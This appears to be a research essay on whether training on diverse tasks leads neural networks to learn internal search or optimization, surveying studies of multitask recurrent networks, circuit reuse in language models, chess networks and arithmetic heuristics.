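The Sokoban network uses the same planning connections on every level, but all its levels have the same rules. A network trained on different kinds of tasks could instead develop a separate part for each task. Training on more tasks would then add more parts without producing a general method.

The 2019 model of optimization power depends on sharing. Its x bits of search help in every instance, although training pays their cost, f(x), only once. Suppose instead that each of N tasks needs its own search procedure. Each task would then have to pay f(x) out of its own share of the training budget P, and the total for each task would be

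P/N − f(x) + x.

If each task needs its own search machinery, search beats tuning only when f(x), the number of training bits needed to produce x bits of search at runtime, is smaller than x. This is true however many tasks there are. If each runtime bit takes 100 training bits, search is never worthwhile, and if f(x) = x², it adds at most a quarter of a bit. Variety therefore favours search only to the extent that different tasks can use the same search machinery.

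However, components shared across tasks don't necessarily perform search. Tasks can share a memory, an edge detector or a rule of thumb, none of which compares options. In the extended version of the model, such shared tuning even weakens the case for search.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Neuroscientists have studied how tasks share circuits in small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and so carry information over time. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one such network of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks included pointing toward a stimulus, pointing away from it, remembering it during a delay, and comparing two stimuli. A separate "rule input" indicated the current task.

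To see which units each task used, they calculated task variance, which measures how much a unit's activity varies across the stimuli of one task. A unit that reacts identically to every stimulus carries no information about them, so its variance is zero. For two tasks A and B, the measure

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

shows which of them a unit mainly serves. A unit with a variance of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B gets 0.5, and a unit that serves only A gets 1.

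The units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in a particular subset of the tasks. Yang and colleagues then silenced one cluster at a time and measured performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster mattered mainly for tasks that required pointing away from the stimulus.

The arrangement was especially clear in two tasks that each presented two streams of information and required the network to judge one and ignore the other. One group of units served the first task, another served the second, and a third served both. Silencing the first group ruined only the first task, while silencing the shared group damaged all the decision tasks. The clusters thus corresponded to processing steps that several tasks could combine, rather than to whole tasks.

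Yang and colleagues could also recombine some of these steps without further training. They replaced the rule input for "remember, then point away" with the sum of the inputs for "point away" and "remember, then point toward", minus the input for "point toward". The network performed the task well. The same arithmetic failed for a family of tasks that required matching two stimuli, so the network had not learned a general way to combine steps.

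### A memory that several tasks use

Lesions show which units a task needs but not what they compute. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined the computations in networks trained on 15 similar tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that persist as long as the input stays the same. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the network settles at one place on the ring and stays there after the stimulus disappears.

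To find out whether two tasks use the same ring, they changed the input gradually from one task's to the other's:

input = (1 − α) × input A + α × input B.

The experimenters raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. They counted the points as shared if the points moved smoothly and their stability did not change. A sudden jump suggested separate mechanisms, although a different path between the two inputs might still have connected them.

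A network trained to point either toward or away from a remembered stimulus used one ring for both tasks. When it had to point away, it reversed the direction before storing it. In the 15-task networks, several tasks that required memory of an exact direction shared a ring, while two tasks that required memory of only its category shared a pair of points. But pointing immediately toward a stimulus and waiting to point away from it had no such structure in common. Tasks in the same network shared structure only if they required similar computations.

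When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster that served delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with such responses. Activity during the earlier stimulus period hardly changed, but during the response period the ring could no longer rotate into the position from which it drives the output.

Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared parts across tasks, which suggests that lack of room for separate parts isn't the main reason for sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that networks share parts because the tasks have steps in common, and that gradient descent may also contribute.

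### Two relevant tasks or fourteen

Shared parts can make a new task quick to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on various sets of tasks, then froze all the existing connections. For the new task, which was to point away from a remembered stimulus, they trained only the connections from a new rule input.

Networks that had learned all 14 other tasks learned this one quickly. So did networks that had learned only two tasks, pointing away after a delay and pointing toward a remembered stimulus. Together, these include both steps the new task requires. Networks whose earlier tasks never involved pointing away learned it much more slowly.

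In this experiment, training on the right two tasks helped the networks about as much as training on fourteen. Adding tasks apparently helps much more when it supplies a missing component than when the components are already present. This agrees with the regression experiments in which breadth and the number of tasks had separate effects.

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports a related benefit in feedforward networks. Training on several tasks produced abstract representations of the input, which allowed the networks to learn new tasks from few examples. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found sharing in monkeys too. The animals reused the same patterns of brain activity when switching between three related tasks.

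A memory ring and a category boundary are general-purpose parts that a network can combine in new ways. The ring stores one direction, and the boundary sorts stimuli into two groups. Neither generates alternative actions and compares their results. These networks therefore learned reusable parts from varied tasks but, as far as the analysis shows, did not learn to optimize.

### Separate systems for faces and objects

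Training on several tasks can also divide a network into specialized parts. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognize both faces and objects. It developed separate systems for the two, although nothing in its design reserved any part for faces. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. Tasks that take the same type of input therefore don't necessarily share processing.

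Developers can also build divisions into a network. In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router typically sends each word or part of a word to only a few of them. A single answer can therefore pass through many experts, and the experts needn't correspond to tasks. Developers also commonly adjust training to give every expert a reasonable share of the text, so an even division of work may result from that adjustment.

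Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that separate structures in a toy network generally did not lead to separate functions. Specialization emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and it changed over time. An expert that receives mostly computer code may therefore still perform a step that other tasks need. To check, researchers would have to switch off the expert and compare how much performance drops on each task, as Yang and colleagues did with their clusters.

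### When two tasks pull in different directions

If g_A and g_B are the gradients of two tasks' training losses, a small gradient-descent step of size η that improves task A changes task B's loss by approximately

−η g_A · g_B.

A gradient step on task A also helps task B if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and harms B if it is negative, a situation known as gradient conflict. If the tasks depend on entirely different parameters, the product is zero and neither affects the other.

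A very small network can illustrate both cases. Suppose it has three tasks:

- Repeat: see a number x, wait, then output x.
- Reverse: see x, wait, then output −x.
- Latest: see x, wait, see a new number y, then output y.

A memory unit multiplies its contents by m during the wait and then adds any new number. With m = 1 it keeps x, and with m = 0 it forgets x.

Repeat and Reverse can share this unit if each has its own output weight. Call the weights v and w, so that the outputs are vmx and wmx. If the loss is half the squared error and x = 1, the gradients for m are

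v(vm − 1) for Repeat and w(wm + 1) for Reverse.

At m = 0.5, v = 0.5 and w = −0.5, both gradients equal −0.375. Gradient descent on either task therefore increases m, which improves memory, even though the tasks require opposite outputs. If they also had to share an output weight, the best compromise would be to output zero every time. The tasks can share the memory subroutine but need different final steps.

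Repeat and Latest can't share the unit in this way. Suppose both have a fixed output weight of 1. Repeat outputs mx and needs m = 1, while Latest outputs mx + y and needs m = 0. With x = 1, their gradients for m are m − 1 and m. At m = 0.5, the gradients of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel and training stops. The network then keeps half of the old number in both tasks, which is wrong for each. Two memory units, one with m = 1 and one with m = 0, would solve the problem.

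A single unit would too if the rule input could set m to a different value for each task. How the network finds out which task it faces therefore affects whether conflict leads to separate parts. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, the rule input was present throughout and could change the dynamics without changing any connections. Tasks with similar computations also put the network into similar states before the stimulus arrived, so it responded to the stimulus in similar ways. A network such as Gato, which has to recognize its task from the input, could use shared parts to recognize tasks and still keep a separate response for each one.

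The effect of network size is less clear. Béna and Goodman found that specialization emerged mainly when resources were tight, while Driscoll and colleagues found sharing even when resources were plentiful. Both results contradict the idea that small networks share circuits across tasks and large ones form specialized modules, but their set-ups differ too much to support a general rule about size. Competing solutions also don't always occupy separate parts of a network. In some small transformers, the memorizing and generalizing circuits shared a layer.

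The type of unit can make separation easier or harder to see. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs and regularization. The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity, influenced the number of clusters most. Among successful networks that used either of two functions with no upper limit, more than 80% formed more than five clusters. Among those that used either of two functions that level off, about 80% formed only two, the lowest number the method allowed. Penalties on large weights or high activity mattered much less.

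Driscoll and colleagues later found similar modules in networks whose activation function levels off, but these modules were spread across combinations of units. Modules tend to line up with individual units when activity can't be negative and training penalizes high activity. Counting specialized units can therefore miss some modules.

The order of training also affects how tasks share units. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on one task after another while protecting the connections that earlier tasks needed. In these networks, most units served both of two closely related tasks, whereas networks trained on all tasks together had a separate group of units for each of the two tasks as well as a shared group.

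### Reused circuits in language models

A circuit in a language model is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an older and fairly small model. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to" with the right name. The other was to give the colour of one of three listed objects.

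The researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, with outputs from a slightly different text. They considered a head important if this changed the model's answer. In both tasks, the model detected a repeated word and used it to decide which earlier word to copy. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

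The circuits differed mostly in how they chose the word. In the name task, three heads steered the copying heads away from the repeated name. These heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too noisy to help. Instead, three other heads gathered information from the question. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The change also affected later heads as expected from the name circuit, which is stronger evidence of a shared method than overlap between the circuits alone.

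Not all tasks overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for judging which number is greater has almost nothing in common with the name circuit. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a type of head that represents the current task. For a given task, 73% of these heads stayed the same when the prompt gave examples instead of instructions, but unrelated tasks often used different heads. The same head can also produce different outputs in different tasks, so tasks that share a head may not use it for the same purpose.

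*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines language models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt and reports a mixture of specialized and shared components. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effects carried over between relations.

### How much an overlap proves

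Large overlaps may also reflect how researchers define a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the perceptrons that follow attention) across six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They then disabled these circuits and measured the loss of accuracy.

With one method for finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, whether or not the tasks were related. Using the first method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits found by the two methods for the same task overlapped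 by only 0.23.

Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons damaged its performance much more than disabling another task's. But few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the components found by the first method. Whether tasks seem to share circuits therefore depends partly on the size of the parts that researchers compare.

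This weakens any argument based only on overlap, but it applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads and also changed the circuit to test their explanation. Later studies of the name circuit also give no simple rule about reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a study in which the circuit still worked on varied prompts but needed additional connections, and cautions against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

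Comparing connections can reveal differences that a comparison of whole blocks would hide. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for ten tasks in five models with between about 2 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the connections of one task's circuit intact while the model performed another task, and replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from an altered input. The score

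(result with the circuit − result on the altered input) / (normal result − result on the altered input)

shows how much of the normal behaviour the circuit preserves. If the normal result is 4, the altered input gives −4 and the circuit gives 2, the score is 0.75.

Similar circuits handled calculations written in digits and in words. Spelling out an expression used a different circuit from calculating the value of the same expression. Circuits for language and arithmetic were largely separate, including those for finding the structure of a sentence and the order of operations in a formula. These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani if different tasks use the same blocks through different connections.

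Circuit sharing can also predict performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models were more likely to solve a problem written in words when they used the circuit that handles the same arithmetic in digits. This held for every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. It depended on the models being good at arithmetic in digits, since a circuit taken from problems that a model couldn't solve didn't predict success.

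*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) traces arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems to a compact set of shared neurons that implement heuristics. For example, such a neuron might favour answers within a certain range when the numbers in the problem fall within another. Several of these heuristics together can single out an answer without any part of the model proposing candidates and checking them. A circuit that works across formats can therefore consist of heuristics rather than the general procedure that the 2019 argument predicts.

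## Whether heuristics can keep pace with diversity

If a collection of heuristics can do arithmetic in several formats, a larger collection might do much more. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thought that, with enough capacity and training, a very large collection of learned heuristics could play chess well, and that AlphaZero without its tree search might already do so.

Hubinger replied that he believed AlphaZero without search was about as strong as an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. He suspected that its network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The commenter then made the stronger claim that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance. Even if a network searched, the commenter expected that a larger one trained in the same way would not. This would make sense if search is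 mainly a way to save storage, because a larger network has room for more heuristics and so needs search less.

### A game without patterns

Another commenter answered with a game in which heuristics don't help. Two players start with an empty string of text and take turns adding an A or a B. After each move, the string is replaced with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can predict its output without computing it. Similar positions therefore lead to unrelated results, and a player can't learn to recognize promising ones. The only way to choose well seems to be to compute where different sequences of moves end.

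A network could memorize this version, since ten moves allow only 1,024 sequences. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, and there are far too many possible strings to memorize. A random sequence of moves wins half the time, so checking seven finds a winning one with probability 1 − 1/2⁷, more than 99%, and takes at most 70 hash computations.

The game is a strong counterexample to the unrestricted claim, but it doesn't show that training would produce a search. A network can't compare sequences unless it can compute SHA-256, and wins and losses give it almost no information about how to do that. A nearly correct version of the function is as useless as none, so this is an extreme case of the reachability problem.

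The critic accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted not yet knowing how to define them. The other commenter suggested that machine learning is itself a realistic task and seems hard to do without search. The critic replied that people, and networks trained to learn, both learn reasonably well without searching, at least under a narrow definition of search. The critic agreed that simulating possible actions is search when someone knows the rules of a system, as in a board game, but usually nobody has such a good model.

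The claim is testable only under a strict definition of a heuristic. Any computation, including a tree search, breaks down into steps simple enough to call heuristics, so under a loose definition no evidence could refute the claim.

The critic raised the issue because a network might have broad abilities but no separate part that holds its objective. It would then be unclear what the network would pursue in new surroundings. The critic thought such a network could be either safer or more dangerous than the optimizers described in the 2019 paper.

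### Search within a fixed amount of computation

The critic did not explain why training would prefer heuristics where search would also work. Ivan Vendrov offered a reason in his 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He was responding to the argument that training favours search because it favours compact solutions, and search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. He objected that short programs can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's.

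Gradient descent looks for the parameters that make the best use of the fixed number of steps and fixed amount of memory a network has for each input. Any steps and memory used to evaluate candidates can't be used to run a better policy. This limit is tight in chess, where each position has about 30 legal moves. Looking at every possible line three moves ahead means evaluating about 27,000 positions, and seven moves ahead means about 22 billion.

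Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He allows that training might favour search in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for heuristics to use. The 2019 argument starts from the same example. But he doubts that realistic training environments have so few regularities.

John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, responded that this picture of search is too narrow. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. People planning a trip to the shops find a free hour and then pick a shop near where they will be at that time, rather than listing complete plans and scoring each one.

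Wentworth argued that many heuristics are general-purpose, so search can be both efficient and general. For example, someone looking for a way through a maze can ignore the walls at first and use the straight-line distance to the goal as a guide. This heuristic works for many starts and goals in mazes and on roads, though it is useless for moderating a debate. Ignoring a constraint and solving the easier problem is also a general way to produce new heuristics.

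Wentworth's other argument is that problems break into sub-problems that the same procedure can solve. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, might go through Sacramento. A route-finder that accepts any start and goal can handle both legs, while one with a fixed destination can't. He expects training on varied problems to favour a few general pieces over many special ones. Compact solutions leave more parameters free to vary, so they make up a larger share of possible parameter settings, and training is more likely to find them.

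In route-finding, for example, search can need far less storage than a lookup table. With 1,000 towns, a table giving the first turn for every pair of start and destination needs 999,000 entries, while a program that searches for routes needs only a list of perhaps a few thousand roads. Doubling the number of towns quadruples the table but only roughly doubles the list. However, a heuristic such as "take the nearest motorway that leads toward the destination" also needs very little storage and often gives a decent route. The value of search therefore also depends on how good the routes must be.

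The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vendrov replied that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, which he would call "not very search-like". Under the 2019 definition, Wentworth's general planner is an optimizer only if it compares options at some point. Their factual disagreement is about how strongly gradient descent favours compact solutions in networks with many spare parameters, and neither tested this experimentally.

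### Strong chess without explicit search

Chess is a good test because both sides of the 2019 exchange used it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play without a hand-written search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to produce about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

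In fast games on Lichess, this player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people and a rating of 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between several systems and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training.

| Player | Hand-written search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
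| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

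The large transformer is far stronger than the 2019 example, AlphaZero's policy network, which is the part that suggests moves. This fits the critic's expectation that scale would make up for the missing search. But making the transformer 30 times larger reduced the share of unsolved puzzles only from 11.1% to 4.6%, while adding a search to Leela's network reduced it from 11.4% to 0.4%. The critic had granted that a hand-written search could improve a network. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether further scaling would close the gap.

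As with the Sokoban networks, the lack of built-in search doesn't show that the transformer plays by heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer might carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. When they varied the depth at a constant number of parameters, a network with four layers solved 40.5% of puzzles, one with eight solved 79.5% and one with sixteen solved 81.3%. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. Extra layers would help a search look further ahead, but they would also help heuristics that build on the results of other heuristics.

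### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a policy network from Leela. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

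If the network looks ahead, it should store information about later moves. To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for the square where the player's second move would end, after the opponent's reply, with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, this weakened the network's preference for the correct first move as much as lowering that move's probability from 50% to 13% would. Replacing the activations for any other square had much smaller effects, except for the first move's destination and the square that differed in the altered position.

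They also found an attention head that passes information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero often had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Other heads follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. When the experimenters blocked the heads for the relevant piece from using the second move's square, the network's preference for the correct first move fell sharply in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network therefore seems to use a small world model to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. A simple probe could read the second move's destination from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from an untrained copy.

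Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along only one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines. Disturbing the squares of one line made the network more likely to choose the other, often even when the disturbed square belonged to a later move. The two lines therefore compete, somewhat like the routes in the Sokoban network.

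Cruz found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they became much weaker with distance. One head appeared to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred early or late in a line. Wentworth's argument about sub-problems would predict this kind of reuse. But different heads mattered in different types of position, and one worked mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

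*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples from another chess transformer. In one position, the model finds a famous long king march first played by the grandmaster Nigel Short. In another, it moves to trap a rook only if a certain pawn is present. These examples show how precisely the model can evaluate positions, but either look-ahead or very detailed heuristics could produce these moves.

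The evidence from Leela makes it hard to claim that networks always use only heuristics on realistic tasks. It doesn't test the critic's prediction that a larger network would search less. Testing that would require comparing look-ahead in networks of different sizes. Leela's training also encourages look-ahead in a way that most training doesn't, because the policy network learns to match the results of a hand-written search.

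### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Networks can settle on heuristics for arithmetic even though a short general method exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the model it describes in most detail, a circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on problems it answers correctly. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the circuit's middle and late layers were enough to produce the right answers.

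Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to such rules. The rules together determine the answer, as in the circuits that work across formats. Nikankin and colleagues found the same mechanism early in training, so it didn't replace an earlier algorithm.

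Rules that combine in this way can cover many cases. In an idealized example with ten rules for each digit, 30 rules cover all 1,000 answers of up to three digits, and 60 rules cover all million answers of up to six digits. In Llama3-8B, 3,200 neurons handle about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with sums up to 1,000, so the model is clearly not storing each answer separately.

Adding operations seems to take more neurons. About 1,400 of the 3,200 neurons important for each operation, or roughly 45%, are important for that operation only. If a fifth operation followed the same pattern, it would need a similar number of its own.

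These results count against the assumption that training always finds the short general method, but they are only indirect evidence about search. Column addition calculates the answer digit by digit and never compares candidate answers, so even a model that had learned it perfectly would not be an optimizer. The experiments also used only numbers up to about 1,000. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help add twelve-digit numbers, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length.

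### How quickly the number of heuristics grows

The dispute depends largely on how many heuristics a network needs as its tasks become more diverse. Let H(D) be the number it needs to reach a given level of performance on D different instances, and suppose learning to search takes as many resources as learning S heuristics. If both methods perform equally well, heuristics take fewer resources as long as H(D) is smaller than S.

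Suppose S is 2,000, a number invented for illustration like the others here. If heuristics combine as they do for digits, H(D) might be 50 × log₂ D. A million instances would then need about 1,000 heuristics, and H(D) would exceed S, favoring search, only above about a trillion (2⁴⁰) instances. If every ten instances need a new heuristic, H(D) is D/10 and exceeds S above 20,000 instances. If instances share so much structure that H(D) stays below 2,000, search is never favored.

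Raising the required level of performance can also change the result. A few rules about developing pieces and protecting the king are enough for a decent game of chess, but solving the last few percent of puzzles may require many rules for exceptional positions. Search could be the more efficient way to handle those positions.

H(D) grows slowly when new instances recombine old patterns. Most chess positions contain familiar elements, such as a pinned piece or an exposed king, and a network can evaluate a new position from the elements it recognizes. H(D) grows quickly when instances share only their rules. The one-player hash game is the extreme case, because nothing except the rules carries over from one starting string to another. Many chess puzzles fall in between, since their elements are familiar but one pawn can decide whether a sacrifice works.

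Chess variants separate the two kinds of novelty. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines a transformer trained to imitate chess moves. It reliably made legal moves even in positions very unlike its training data, but its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces, and to Horde, where one side has many pawns instead of the usual pieces. Algorithms with explicit search did better. Against people on Lichess, however, the network played Chess960 almost as well as normal chess. Its knowledge of how pieces move evidently carried over better than its knowledge of which moves are good, as one would expect if much of its strategy consists of heuristics fitted to ordinary positions.

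Nobody seems to have measured H(D) for a realistic task, but the method of Nikankin and colleagues might work for arithmetic. Researchers could train models on numbers up to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and count the neurons each model needs to reach the same accuracy. Heuristics can easily keep pace if the count rises with the number of digits, but not if it rises with the number of different problems. A comparable test of search would need a task with real choices, such as route-finding on maps of increasing size.

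### Heuristics that guide or overrule a search

A network can combine heuristics with search. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently, and Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. This also partly answers his objection about computation. Suppose a network can evaluate about 130 chess positions in a single pass. If it considers all 30 moves at each turn, it can look only one move ahead, because looking two moves ahead would require evaluating 900 positions. If heuristics narrow the choice to the two best moves at each turn, it can look seven moves ahead, since 2⁷ is 128.

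AlphaZero and Leela combine heuristics with a hand-written search that runs outside the network. The network guides the search and learns from its results. A parent in the 2019 discussion described something similar in a child playing logic puzzles. At first the child tried moves at random and took them back. With practice she recognized solutions earlier and sometimes saw them at once, but when the puzzles changed she had to go back to trial and error. In this pattern, new kinds of task increase the need for search, and practice on them gradually reduces it.

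Heuristics can also override a search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such cases, repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them, and found that look-ahead was working normally.

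The rejected moves usually involved a sacrifice, and the network typically played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift toward safe play. When they changed the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, but the change also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before.

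The training signal doesn't seem to be at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The final layer, where most of the overruling happens, also helps overall, since removing it lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

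Finding look-ahead in a network therefore doesn't show how much the look-ahead contributes to the network's choices. To test whether diversity increases that contribution, researchers could train several chess networks, each on more varied positions than the last, then disable the look-ahead heads in each and compare how much playing strength the networks lose.

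## Language-model pretraining on varied text

Unlike a chess network, which trains on a single game, a language model trains on text about almost everything. It learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If varied training pushes networks toward learned optimization, pretraining on such text should be likely to produce it, though the 2019 argument depends on a particular kind of variety that web text may not have much of.

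### Documents as tasks

Each document in a language model's training data can count as a new task, which the network infers from the part it has already seen. Predicting how a document continues depends on what kind of document it is, since recipes, court judgments and tide tables follow different rules. It often also depends on details particular to that document, such as who is married to whom in a novel or what a symbol means in a proof.

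The training text is also too large to store. Suppose a network with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. Even if compression reduced each token to two bits, the text would take up 200 bits per parameter, but developers commonly use only 16 bits for each parameter. The network therefore has to rely on what documents have in common.

One argument against pretraining pushing networks toward learned optimization is that documents have a lot in common. Websites copy one another and repeat the same legal notices, and even recipes and court judgments share a grammar. In the 2019 model, N is the number of completely distinct policies, not documents, so a billion documents could amount to a fairly small N. Many tokens also depend mainly on nearby words, as "of" does after "in spite".

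Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for signs that models prepare further ahead. They had three open models continue passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict a later token from the model's internal state at an earlier one. The probes did worse as the distance between the tokens grew, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing by overall word frequency. A probe for the exact token would miss a vaguer plan, such as a topic for the next sentence, but the result gives no evidence that models routinely select specific words far in advance.

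Pretraining also never requires the network to act. When an agent in a maze turns left, it changes where it ends up, and its reward depends on its location. During pretraining, the next token comes from the document whatever the network predicted, so the network has no consequences to plan for. But the people who wrote the documents had goals, and a network predicts their words better if it can infer those goals.

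Take a rhyming couplet, with invented numbers. The first line ends in "grab it", and the poet will end the second with either "rabbit" (probability 0.6) or "habit" (0.4). The best prediction for the next word averages over the possible endings r:

P(word) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(word | r).

Pretraining can reward a network for looking ahead without rewarding it for pursuing a goal. For example, a line of a poem might end in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. If "like" comes next with probability 0.5 when the ending is "rabbit" and 0.1 when it is "habit", the network should give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. To do this, it has to take both endings into account before either appears, but it doesn't have to choose one. It doesn't have to choose when it writes a poem itself, either. If it happens to write "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to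 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, and later words can determine the ending.

### Clusters and long tails

Language models learn in context even though their developers don't design pretraining to teach it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of language might be responsible by training transformers on images of handwritten characters, whose statistics they could control.

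Chan and colleagues used a design in which a network can label the last character in a sequence from memory or from the labelled characters before it. They tested in-context learning on classes absent from training. Singh and colleagues later ran the same design for much longer.

One feature they varied was burstiness, the tendency of words to occur in clusters. A surname that is rare in the language may appear twenty times in one article. In a bursty training sequence, the class of the final character appeared three times among the labelled characters. Another class also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences learned better in context and memorized less.

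Chan and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping 90% of the sequences bursty. In-context learning improved as they went from 100 classes to 1,600, and again when they made 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters. Each class appeared less often when there were more of them, but even after the same number of appearances per class, a network trained on 1,600 classes had memorized much less than one trained on fewer. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It also improved when a class could have different labels in different sequences, or when the members of a class looked less alike.

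These networks either memorized or learned in context, whereas language models do both. A possible reason is that natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones. The frequency of the word at rank x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, with α close to 1. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of draws, and thousands of rare ones share the rest. Networks trained on this distribution memorized the common classes and learned new ones in context. When all classes were equally common, networks only learned in context, and when the distribution was much steeper, they mostly memorized. The varied part of a text collection may be its many rare items, while a network can store the common ones.

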